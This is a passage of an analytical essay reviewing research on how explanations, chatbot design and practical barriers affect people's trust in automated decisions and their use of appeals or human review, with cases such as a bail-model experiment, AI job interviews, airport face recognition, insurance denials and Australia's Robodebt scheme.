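Giving a machine a friendly voice could make people more or less likely to request human review. If it weakens the machine heuristic, as Sundar suggested, people might question decisions more. But a chatbot that sounds attentive might satisfy people who wanted someone to listen to them, even if it can't change the decision.

Participants in *Watching AI Think* described an emotionally supportive chatbot's pauses as time spent thinking about them and their needs. When the chatbot offered expertise instead, they described a more mechanical effort to produce a good suggestion, and reported trusting it more. People might therefore accept a benefits agency's chatbot more readily if it appears competent than if it appears kind.

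Chen and colleagues describe other studies with mixed results. In a study by Schanke and colleagues, human-like cues in a retailer's chatbot affected whether customers accepted its offers. Han and colleagues found that cheerfulness improved customers' opinion of a service less when it came from an AI agent than when it came from a human employee, partly because customers didn't expect it from an AI. In a laboratory experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues, a delay before a chatbot's reply had opposite effects on people's sense that someone was there and on their intention to use the chatbot, and the effects also differed between new and experienced users.

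The compar:IA votes suggest another way a fluent chatbot could reduce requests for a person. If an agency's chatbot explains a benefit cut in text that appears gradually as the claimant reads, she may find it more complete and correct than the same words shown all at once. But a chat also makes it easier than a letter does to ask to speak to someone. The votes measured which answer people preferred, so they can't show which effect would be stronger.

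People may not know when they have reached a human. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas in customer service chats, where human agents used AI to help them reply. Customers who had just seen a chatbot fail to understand them took unusually fast replies from these agents as a sign that they were still talking to the chatbot, and their mood worsened. A claimant in the same position might give up just after a person has taken over her case. If the chatbot seems human enough, she might instead stop asking for a human because she thinks she has already spoken to one.

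## Explanations that raise or lower trust

Oesterling and colleagues warn that explanations often inflate trust, and that even an incorrect or misleading explanation can increase it "by a factor of almost 10". They cite one experiment for each claim. But the experiment cited for the tenfold figure had no group without an explanation. In the other, people who got explanations reported about as much trust as people who didn't, or less.

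### How an explanation can hide the real rule

Many automated systems are too complex for anyone to see directly why they made a decision. Engineers often build a simpler set of rules that imitates the system and present those rules as the explanation. They judge the rules by their fidelity, which is how often the rules and the system give the same answer.

A set of rules can have high fidelity and still give the wrong reasons. Suppose a lender's software refuses everyone who was born abroad. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 were born abroad, and 196 of those have a credit history of less than five years, as do 16 of the 800 applicants born in the country. The lender tells everyone that the software refuses people with less than five years of credit history. This rule gives the same answer as the software for 980 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 98 per cent, although the software never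 uses credit history.

Anyone who could see all 20 exceptions could tell that the lender's explanation was not the real rule. The software refused four people born abroad who had long credit histories, and accepted 16 people born in the country who had short ones. But each applicant sees only her own result. A woman who moved to the country three years ago gets a refusal that fits the explanation. She may think it reasonable and let it stand, though she would probably contest it if she knew the real rule.

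In the extreme case, everyone born abroad has a short history and nobody else does. Fidelity is then 100 per cent, so comparing the software's answers with the explanation can't expose the real rule. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead in this way. More generally, they showed that an explanation can leave out a feature people object to, such as race, and still imitate the system well if that feature can be inferred from others, such as postcode.

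### A bail model and 41 law students

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether misleading explanations would change people's opinion of a system. They used court records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail, which listed 37 facts about each defendant and whether the defendant had fled or committed another crime. They asked 47 law students which of these facts a model should use to predict who was risky. The students objected most to race and gender, and thought previous jail time and missed court dates were the most relevant.

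The researchers built a model that the students ought to dislike. It used race and gender, and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. One of its rules labelled Black men who didn't pay rent as risky. Its predictions were correct for about 83 per cent of defendants it hadn't been trained on.

They then had a computer search for short lists of rules that imitated this model closely. They got three different explanations of the same model by forbidding some facts and favouring others. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

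| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The students' written reasons fit these results, since they mostly depended on whether race and gender appeared in the explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani had also warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning seems to have had little effect.

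The tenfold figure, which the researchers give as 9.8, compares the 88 per cent for a misleading explanation with the 9.1 per cent for the model's real rules. Nobody judged the model without seeing any rules, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation raises trust. Leaving out the facts students objected to did raise it. Students who saw race and gender in an explanation trusted the model about as little as those who saw its real rules.

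The tenfold figure is also imprecise, because each group had only about ten people. A share of 9.1 per cent is one person in eleven, so if one more person in that group had been willing to deploy the model, the share would have been 18 per cent and the increase less than fivefold. A gap between 9 and 88 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance even in groups this small, but the experiment was too small to show whether the true ratio is nearer to four or to twenty.

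The students were also deciding whether courts should use the model at all, based on rules that covered every defendant. A defendant whom the model has rated high-risk has to decide whether to challenge the rating in his own case, and he can go to jail if he chooses wrongly. He might appeal even if he considers the model broadly sensible, or not appeal even if he considers it racist, because he expects the judge to follow its rating.

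The six remaining students could explore the model by asking for different explanations, such as one that showed how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but the result makes sense because whoever writes a fixed explanation chooses what to leave out. If the lender allowed it, the woman who was refused could learn the real rule by asking what the software would have done if she had been born in the country.

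*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) did include a group without an explanation. Roughly 200 people judged hiring decisions that came with a reason based on the applicant's experience, an openly discriminatory reason or no reason. They thought the decisions with a discriminatory reason were more unfair than the others, including those with no reason. So an explanation can make people think worse of a decision than if they had been given none. But the researchers pointed out that employers wouldn't give such a reason, because in many places admitting to discrimination is illegal. An employer who discriminates has a strong incentive to give the kind of explanation that 88 per cent of the law students found acceptable.

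### Highlighted words in offensive tweets

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, also compared explanations with no explanation. Oesterling and colleagues cited this experiment for the view that explanations inflate trust. Its 327 participants, of whom 286 gave usable answers, imagined managing a company's social media. They marked 15 tweets as offensive or not. Then they marked the same 15 tweets again, described as "very similar" ones, with a program's verdict on each.

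Papenmeier and colleagues used three programs, which were right 97, 76 and 3 per cent of the time. They trained the worst one on reversed labels. Each participant saw the verdicts of one program. One group saw only the verdicts, a second also saw highlights on the four words in each tweet that had most influenced the program, and a third saw highlights on four words picked at random.

The researchers measured trust with a 19-item questionnaire. They also measured how often people gave up a correct answer for the program's wrong one, as a share of the times they could have done so.

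| Program's accuracy | Highlighted words | Reported trust | Gave up a correct answer for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 97% | Influential | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 76% | Influential | 2.6 | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| 3% | Influential | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |

Accuracy affected reported trust more than explanations did. Highlighting words, whether influential or random, lowered trust in the best program, perhaps because it relied on statistical patterns that looked odd to people who expected it to reason as they did. For the program that was 76 per cent accurate, highlighting random words lowered trust, while highlighting influential words made no difference. No explanation raised trust in the worst program.

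People could tell that the worst program was bad because they could read the tweets and had 15 chances to compare its verdicts with their own. A tenant who gets one refusal and can't see the file behind it can't make that comparison. A plausible explanation might therefore do more to raise trust in bad screening software than in the bad tweet program, but nobody tested that in this study.

The reported trust contradicts the claim that Oesterling and colleagues cited the study to support. The behaviour gives them some support, since people who saw the influential words were six times as likely to follow the best program when it was wrong (36 per cent against 6 per cent). However, that program made so few mistakes that each participant had only about one chance to do so, and with around 30 people in each group, those percentages represent about eleven people and two. The influential words had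 no such effect with the other two programs. Papenmeier and colleagues called this measure of behaviour ambiguous and highly variable, and said that it needed validating.

### Reasons with nothing in them

To explain why people's behavior might differ from what they say, Papenmeier and colleagues cited a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and two other psychologists. People complied with requests much less often when no reason was given, but a nonsensical reason worked almost as well as a meaningful one. Langer proposed that people who aren't paying attention respond to being given a reason, whatever it is. When complying had bigger consequences, people paid attention, and meaningful reasons worked better than nonsensical ones.

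An agency's letter might tell a claimant, "We have reduced your payment because you did not meet the criteria for a higher amount." This is worded as a reason, but she learns nothing from it. If Langer's finding applies to such letters, she is more likely to accept the empty reason when she loses $5 a month than when she loses her whole benefit. Misplaced trust in a machine's accuracy also matters most for small sums, so an empty reason could make that problem worse. But the people in Langer's experiment were deciding whether to do someone a favour, and a claimant who has lost money may read the letter more carefully than they listened to the request.

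Language models make it easy to write reasons that sound specific. A letting agent could use one to write every rejection letter, including a fluent paragraph about each applicant's income and rental history. Oesterling and colleagues warned that it is unclear whether explanations written by language models are faithful to what happens inside the model or just imitate explanations in the training data. They cited work by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful explanations from models that set out their reasoning step by step.

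The risk seems greater if the language model is explaining another program's decision. If it has only the applicant's file and the result, it can produce a sensible reason for refusing her without any information about why the other program did so. The letting agent can't easily check whether the letter reflects how the program made its decision, because a sentence about one applicant doesn't predict what the program will do with the next.

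Some of these letters can be checked. If a tenant reads in her letter that another $200 a month in income would have been enough, the agent can enter the higher income and see whether the program accepts her. Oesterling and colleagues describe this as the way to test any explanation of what would have changed the result. The tenant usually can't run the test herself, and she has little reason to ask for it if the letter sounds right.

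### When a clear explanation supports bad advice

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied how an honest explanation might lead people to rely on a system too much. They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI system. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the system. The researchers altered some of the data so that the advice was wrong half the time, and didn't tell participants whether their judgments were right.

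Over the 12 tasks, people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one about 1.0 times on average, and from a wrong answer to a correct one 0.6 times, so they would have done slightly better without the advice.

People who got explanations felt more able to see how the system reached its advice. Those who found the system more transparent in this way also tended to trust its competence more and hold it more responsible for the results, and both of these went with following more wrong advice. But among people who trusted its competence equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent followed less wrong advice. Overall, people who found the system more transparent made slightly more mistakes.

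Matschak and colleagues concluded that explanations can cause automation bias, but their most direct comparison offers weak support. Receiving an explanation had a correlation of only 0.105 with how much wrong advice participants followed. That is roughly 0.3 extra mistakes in 12 tasks, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The stronger results compare people who found the system clear with people who didn't, a difference the researchers couldn't assign at random. Participants also rated the system after finishing the tasks, so those who had followed it a lot may have rated it more generously to make sense of what they had done.

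These participants were operators, who can shift responsibility onto a machine for judgements they are supposed to make. A claimant has no such responsibility to shift, because the agency makes the decision. Greater trust in the software's competence could still lower her estimate of p, the chance that the decision is wrong.

In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), Visser, Peters and colleagues describe the evidence on whether explanations raise trust as mixed or inconclusive. One possible reason, which they take from Kastner and colleagues, is that an explanation can reveal faults people would otherwise miss. They also criticise treating higher trust as the goal, since people should rely on a system only when it is right.

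Visser and colleagues suggest treating distrust as separate from a lack of trust. A person can think highly of a system and still watch for particular things that might go wrong. That attitude would be useful to someone deciding whether to appeal, since a claimant who believes the agency's software is usually right could still check whether it used this year's rent.

### Explanations as grounds for an appeal

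An explanation can also expose a mistake, such as someone else's eviction on a tenant's file. The tenant then knows what evidence to send, which should help a reviewer correct the mistake.

People seem to understand that explanations can help them contest a decision. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of public attitudes to AI decisions, an American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." The study also records the possibility that an explanation might show someone there is no reason to appeal. In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller found that policy submissions treated an explanation as necessary for deciding whether to contest a decision. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) argue that people need solid arguments to contest a decision meaningfully, and need explanations to make those arguments.

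Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, noted that European law lets people contest a decision without first getting an explanation, though having one might help. People can also ask a reviewer to look again without knowing what went wrong, though they'll have less to say.

Not every accurate explanation provides grounds for an appeal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes between information that helps people get a different decision next time and information that helps them show this one was wrong. In a counterfactual explanation, for example, a lender might tell a man that he would have got the loan if he had earned $300 more a month. This gives him something to aim for, but it assumes that the refusal was correct. It might distract him from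 asking whether the lender recorded his income properly.

Freiesleben and colleagues also examined the idea that people can spot errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and tells her she would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger one. That seems backwards to her, and if she is right, the model is inaccurate for some people similar to her. It isn't necessarily wrong about her, because a model without this flaw might have refused her too. Since most models are wrong about somebody, the bank could accept her point and keep its decision.

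Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a wrong fact in the file is much better evidence. Their examples include public records that belong to someone else with the same name, which is roughly what happened to the tenant. To find such errors, people need to see the data the system used about them. Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to enter corrected data and see the new result. If the program accepts the tenant once it no longer counts the eviction, the landlord can't defend the refusal without questioning his own software.

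Sometimes the data are correct but leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating, who could produce her notes, early drafts or the document's version history. An explanation of the accusation wouldn't include this evidence, but it could help her see what evidence the software didn't use. As with the professor's broken leg, the person affected is the one most likely to know the missing fact.

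They also propose a kind of evidence that only the organisation could provide. Suppose a bank trains 100 models on the same data. The models are about equally accurate and differ only in reasonable or arbitrary choices made during training. For one applicant, 35 of the models would approve the loan and 65 would refuse it. If the bank ought to approve her on the information it has, 65 of the models are wrong, and if it ought to refuse her, 35 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

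This isn't quite the same as p, because it describes a random model before anyone knows its answer, and she already knows hers refused her. But it shows her that the refusal depended partly on luck. An ordinary explanation of the bank's chosen model wouldn't reveal this, and might make the refusal seem inevitable. Freiesleben and colleagues think organisations should tell people how much such models disagree about them.

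People with good grounds for a challenge may still fail to get a decision changed. According to *Beyond Explanation* (2026), research and regulation have focused on telling people why a system made a decision. People also need access to evidence, somewhere to take a challenge, clear standards for judging it and a remedy if they win. These mostly affect r, the chance that a reviewer corrects an error. An explanation that convinces the tenant she is right won't get her the flat if the only person she can complain to can't change the decision.

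*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that when an official makes the final decision with advice from a model, the person affected has to understand both the model and how the official used its advice. An explanation of the model alone could lead her to challenge the wrong part of the decision.

### Explanations and the number of appeals

None of the experiments described here measured whether explanations change how often people appeal. Their participants said whether they would deploy a model, rated their trust or a decision's fairness, or changed their answers after getting advice. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) similarly complained that most research on explanations and fairness had looked at explanations in isolation, not in relation to people's right to contest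 decisions. The claim that explanations make people less likely to ask for human review is therefore still a guess.

Counting appeals also wouldn't be enough. Suppose screening software refuses 1,000 tenants, 100 of them wrongly because of someone else's eviction. An appeal takes $60 worth of time, a successful one is worth $1,000, and reviewers correct four in five errors. If the letters give no reasons, and the tenants correctly guess that one refusal in ten is wrong, an appeal is worth $80 to each of them. So all 1,000 appeal, and 80 get their flats.

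Now suppose each letter describes the eviction that led to the refusal. The 100 tenants who don't recognise it appeal, and the other 900 see that the record is theirs and don't. As before, 80 people get their flats, but appeals fall by 90 per cent and 900 people save $60 each. If the tenants had instead guessed that one refusal in twenty was wrong, nobody would have appealed without the explanation, and the letters would have raised the number of appeals from zero to 100.

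A misleading letter could also reduce appeals. If the landlord told all 1,000 tenants that their rental history was "insufficient", some of the 100 might believe it and lose a flat they should have had. A fall in appeals would look much the same in the landlord's records whether the letters had informed people or fooled them. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know which refusals were wrong and count appeals against them separately.

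## How often people use a human option, and why they do not

In 2025, 13,396 job applicants in the Philippines could choose whether a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed them. Of the 13,079 who made a choice, 10,255 (78 per cent) picked the AI. They were part of a field experiment that Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran with a company that recruits customer service staff. The company received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two.

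However, human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and the applicants knew this. After each interview, a recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the results of a language and reasoning test. The experiment therefore shows that people will choose an AI interviewer when they could have a human one, but it did not test whether they would let an AI make the hiring decision.

Jabarian and Henkel suggest that convenience was a main reason applicants chose the AI. It could interview them whenever they liked, even straight after the invitation, and its interviews took place much sooner than the recruiters'. Among people who applied remotely, 82 per cent chose the AI, compared with 69 per cent of those who came to one of the company's offices, where a recruiter asked them which they wanted. The AI also called applicants who were slow to choose, explained how it worked and asked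 them to decide, which may have led some of them to choose it.

Attitudes to AI mattered less. In a follow-up survey, 77 per cent of those who expected AI to affect them positively at work had chosen the AI interviewer, compared with 65 per cent of those who expected a negative effect. Since most of the pessimists chose the AI, most people's choice can't have depended on a high opinion of it. However, only about one in seven recipients completed the survey, and the question was about AI's effect on their working lives, not its accuracy or fairness.

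There is slight evidence that impartiality may have played a part. Among survey respondents who had no choice of interviewer, 3.3 per cent of those who talked to the AI felt that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0 per cent of those who talked to a recruiter. Some applicants who had a choice might have expected this difference, but the survey figures can't show whether they did.

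Choosing the AI probably didn't hurt applicants, either. When the company assigned the interviewer, 9.7 per cent of applicants got a job offer after an AI interview and 8.7 per cent after a human one. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a revised version of the study, also reports that workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. However, 5 per cent of the people assigned to the AI ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine.

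Choosing an interviewer can hurt applicants if employers draw conclusions from the choice. Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human. In follow-up research described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi used the data to model what would happen if employers treated the choice as a sign of ability. In the model, weaker applicants would do worse than if the company had assigned interviewers at random. If employers ignored the choice, applicants would benefit from having it. Asking for a human would make a good impression in this setting, but a landlord might see the same request as a sign of a difficult tenant.

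### Opting out of face recognition

People also rarely opt out of face recognition at American borders. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses software to compare travellers' faces with photographs on file, but citizens can have someone check their passport by hand instead. According to Biometric Update's *DHS expands biometric entry exit program*, CBP's figures suggest that 0.28 per cent of passengers leaving by air opt out, as do 0.13 per cent of those arriving by air and 0.21 per cent of people crossing on foot.

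The true opt-out rates among people with a choice may be higher. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP issues rule to collect facial images and biometric information of noncitizens* explains that, under a rule that took effect in December 2025, US citizens may opt out but CBP can require photographs from everyone else. If CBP's percentages count all travellers and only half of them are citizens, the rate among departing passengers who could opt out would still be only 0.56 per cent.

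The other 99 per cent do not necessarily trust the software. Face recognition at a border confirms a traveller's identity, and if it fails to recognise her, she can show an officer her passport. She therefore has little reason to opt out to avoid an error. People who do opt out are probably more worried about what the government will do with their photographs than about errors.

Many travellers may also not know they have a choice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that signs from US Customs and Border Protection had given limited information about how to opt out (GAO, 2022). Biometric Update reported that airline contractors were often unsure what to do when someone asked.

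The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses similar software at airport security checkpoints. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI, collected 420 reports from travellers at 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. According to the University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology*, 99 per cent said nobody had told them aloud that they could opt out, and half did not report seeing a sign. In Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025), the League's founder, Joy Buolamwini, says that 74 per cent didn't know they could opt out.

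These travellers weren't a random sample. According to *Comply to Fly?*, the Algorithmic Justice League asked for reports in a campaign that also told people about their right to opt out. The League's supporters are probably more critical of face recognition than most travellers, and more likely to report a bad experience. But they should also be more likely to know about this right, so the share of ordinary travellers who are unaware of it could be even higher than 74 per cent.

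### Appeals against health insurers

American patients rarely appeal when health insurers deny their claims. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed the plans that insurers sell through the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov. In 2023 these insurers denied about 73 million claims for treatment by doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19 per cent of the total. Patients appealed against fewer than 1 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 44 per cent of the decisions they reconsidered.

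Appeals are more common when the insurer refuses in advance. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the public insurance for older Americans, often require approval before treatment. KFF found that they wholly or partly turned down 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of these refusals, and 81.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. We would expect more appeals against advance refusals if people respond to what is at stake. A patient who can't have an operation until the insurer agrees has more to gain from an appeal than one who has already had it, and her doctor may do the paperwork.

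Some denied claims also give the patient nothing to appeal. Insurers deny some claims because a clinic sent the same bill twice or left out a code, and the clinic can correct the form and resubmit it. In KFF's marketplace data, only about 6 per cent of in-network denials were for lack of medical necessity, the kind that most resembles a disputed judgement about care. The appeal rate for those denials could be well above 1 per cent.

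KFF's figures don't show how many denials were automated. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that software at Cigna, a large insurer, picked out claims in which a test didn't match the listed diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna reportedly expected about 5 per cent of patients to appeal. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and said the system sped up payments to doctors.

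A patient who received one of these denials might have assumed that a doctor had read her file, even though software had done most of the work. If so, trust in machines doesn't explain why she didn't appeal, but trust in the doctor might.

### Appeals against content moderation

Social media companies automate many decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, platforms must give users reasons for such decisions and say whether they used automation. Large platforms must also handle complaints free of charge, and can't let software alone decide them. According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in roughly the first two years of the system, and platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them.

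These are large numbers, but platforms report billions of decisions a year, so users contest only a small share. The Commission's total includes decisions by human moderators as well as automated ones, and many of the decisions concern spam or banned product listings. Someone who repeatedly posts adverts for fake watches knows why they were removed, so his failure to appeal is weak evidence about trust in machines.

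Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about moderation. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) reports that 230 of them had appealed against a decision and 245 had chosen not to. The appeal rate among those 475 people was 48 per cent, many times the rate for insurance claims. But Myers West found participants through a website that collected complaints about online censorship, whose visitors are already unhappy about a decision. Some of the platforms also offered no way to appeal, and their moderation systems used both people and software.

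The share of people who use a human option ranges from about one in 800 to almost one in two, depending on what they are choosing and who is counted, so no single figure could represent how willing people are to let a machine decide.

### What people say they want

From surveys, one would expect people to use a human option much more often than they do. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 71 per cent of Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, nearly seven in ten Americans were uncomfortable with landlords using AI to screen tenants, and about nine in ten wanted the chance to correct wrong information if a program had used it to reject them for a job. In Britain, about two-thirds of respondents to a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions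 would make them more comfortable with AI.

These answers don't necessarily contradict the behaviour. People can object to a machine making the final hiring decision and still choose an AI interviewer when a human will decide, as the applicants in the Philippines did. They can also want the right to appeal without expecting to use it often. And using a human option can mean waiting three weeks or looking for five-year-old payslips, while saying in a survey that you want one takes little effort.

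In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) included some of these drawbacks in an experiment on how people would want an algorithm's decision about them to be reviewed. Participants repeatedly chose between review processes that differed in who did the review, whether they could take part, and how long it took. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick result, and they considered human review with participation the fairest. In their explanations, they mentioned dignity, the chance of a better outcome, and wanting someone to understand their situation fully.

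Who reviews the decision may matter too. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite research on fair procedures in which people thought an appeal was less fair if the original decision-maker heard it. A person reviewing a machine's decision is a different decision-maker, but an applicant may not see it that way if the reviewer works for the same company and starts from the program's decision.

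*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, describes two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the employer.

But an appeal doesn't always reassure people. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) tested several kinds of appeal in an online experiment about Facebook account suspensions. None of them made people see the decision as fairer or more trustworthy, or feel more in control, than having no appeal did. In their written appeals, some participants also objected to the use of automation, and some to content moderation itself. A reviewer who can only restore or remove one account can't resolve those complaints.

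### What successful appeals can't show

When insurers reverse four out of five refusals on appeal, that rate may not apply to the patients who didn't appeal, because patients decide for themselves whether to appeal, and those who do may have different cases from those who don't.

If people appeal against 100 of 10,000 refusals and reviewers reverse 80, the overturn rate is 80 per cent. Assuming that reviewers are always right, 80 of those 100 refusals were wrong and 20 were right, but we know nothing about the other 9,900. Without further assumptions, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.8 per cent (80 refusals), if the other 9,900 were all right, to 99.8 per cent (9,980 refusals), if they were all wrong.

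The Medicare Advantage figures have the same problem. If we count every full or partial reversal as a mistake by the insurer, successful appeals account for about 9.6 per cent of refusals and failed ones for about 2.1 per cent. The share of wrong refusals could therefore be anywhere from 9.6 to 97.9 per cent. This range is narrower than the one in the example because more people appealed, but it is still too wide to be of much use.

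Whether people appeal may depend on how strong their case is and on how much time, money and confidence they have. People with strong cases are commonly assumed to be more likely to appeal. For example, a tenant who has never been evicted knows that her file is wrong, so she has more to say than a tenant with a real eviction. If the strength of the case matters most, the refusals that nobody appeals are mostly correct, and people lose little by not appealing. But a single mother with two jobs might not appeal over a strong case, while a retired lawyer might appeal over a weak one. If these differences in time, money and confidence matter more, the people who don't appeal could have cases as good as those who do, or better.

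An agency could estimate how many uncontested refusals were wrong by reviewing a random sample of them. If it reviewed 200 of the 9,900 and found that 60 were wrong, it could estimate that about 30 per cent of all uncontested refusals, or 2,970, were wrong. Adding the 80 known mistakes gives about 3,050 out of 10,000. Michigan reviewed all its uncontested fraud findings, so its figures are much more informative than an ordinary overturn rate.

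Another method is to encourage a random group of people to appeal. Suppose 1,000 refused claimants would normally file 10 appeals and win 8. The agency phones another 1,000, chosen at random, to offer help with the form, and they file 110 appeals and win 48. The extra 100 appeals produced 40 wins, so people who appealed only because of the call won 40 per cent of the time, half as often as those who appealed unprompted. They would still have been worse off not appealing if a 40 per cent chance of winning was worth the effort.

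### Why people don't ask

The simplest reason is that people don't know about the option, and there is good evidence for this outside airports. In a 2023 KFF survey, only about four in ten insured Americans knew they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, asked people in 2023 why they hadn't challenged medical bills they believed were wrong. The most common answer was that they weren't sure they had the right to.

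In those cases people at least received a bill or a refusal. *Conceptualising Contestability* cites reports that some American states did not even tell people that an algorithm had made a decision about them, or told them too little about how to appeal. People could go to court over such failures, but cost, time and not knowing their legal rights often stopped them.

Effort deters people who do know about the option, and how long they expect it to take matters as much as how long it takes. Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* reports that a TSA agent wrongly told Jeff Merkley, a US senator, that opting out of face recognition would cause delays. A traveller with a plane to catch might well give in when told this, just as applicants give up on a long online form.

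Others don't appeal because they expect nothing to come of it. Some of the 245 people in Myers West's survey who hadn't appealed said they didn't expect a response, and others said they didn't know how to appeal. The experience of those who did appeal suggests that doubting they would get a response was realistic. Lyons and colleagues report that some appellants in the survey never got a reply or a resolution, and some complained that no human had been involved.

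People may also fear that asking for a human check will make things worse. Of the travellers in the Algorithmic Justice League's survey who opted out of face recognition, 67 per cent reported bad treatment by security officers, such as verbal abuse, public shaming or what felt like extra scrutiny. The respondents were volunteers, so the true rate may be lower. A traveller who has watched an officer shout at another passenger may accept a face scan to avoid the same treatment, whether or not they think it is accurate.

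The earlier model of an appeal doesn't include the risk of retaliation. In that model, the man whose unemployment payments were cut stood to gain $300 on average by appealing. Suppose he also thinks there is a one in ten chance that the agency will respond by going through his whole claims history, which would cost him $4,000 in stress, lost time and suspended payments. That risk lowers the value of appealing by $400, turning the average gain into a $100 loss, so he'll let the cut stand. Even a small risk of retaliation can deter someone with a good case, particularly if they depend on the agency for next month's rent.

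### Robodebt

Most of these reasons applied to Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it claimed to have overpaid. Software compared people's annual income in tax office records with the earnings they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply records to explain the difference, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

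This method produces false debts for anyone with irregular work. For example, a woman might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she is earning nothing. The software correctly calculates that her income averages $1,000 a fortnight over the year, but it wrongly assumes she earned that amount every fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while she was on benefits.

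Before Robodebt, staff did more of this checking and could ask employers for records. Under the scheme, people had to prove that they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips from several years before. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone wasn't a lawful basis for a debt, and in 2020 it announced that it would refund A$721 million that people had paid towards about 470,000 debts.

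A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. Early letters sent people to a website and left out the phone number of the staff who handled these reviews. Some letters went to old addresses, so people first learned of the debt when the agency began deducting money from their payments or a debt collector called. These people couldn't have contested the calculation when the agency made it, regardless of their views on computers.

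Some people did appeal and won. From March 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department kept using the method and didn't challenge these rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have been public and binding. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way to learn that the argument worked, and the successful appeals gave them no reason to suspect a mistake.

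The commission also found evidence that people had reason to fear speaking up. When people criticised the scheme in the press, the government gave journalists information about the critics' benefit claims. The commission concluded that the minister responsible had abused his power by using such information to discourage criticism.

Some people who paid may have believed the letter. A woman who had thrown away her old payslips had no record to check the department's figure against, and might have assumed she had made a mistake on her forms. But she would have been trusting a government department, and could have trusted a letter from a clerk in the same way.

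### How much of this is trust in machines

None of these studies measures how much non-use is due to trust in machines. The reasons that Lyons and colleagues report from Myers West's survey are practical. The airport and insurance surveys suggest that the main reason is that people don't know about the option. Jabarian and Henkel's survey comes closest, with a gap of 12 percentage points between optimists and pessimists about AI. But people in that survey were choosing an interviewer rather than whether to seek human review, and those with different attitudes to AI may also differ in age or experience.

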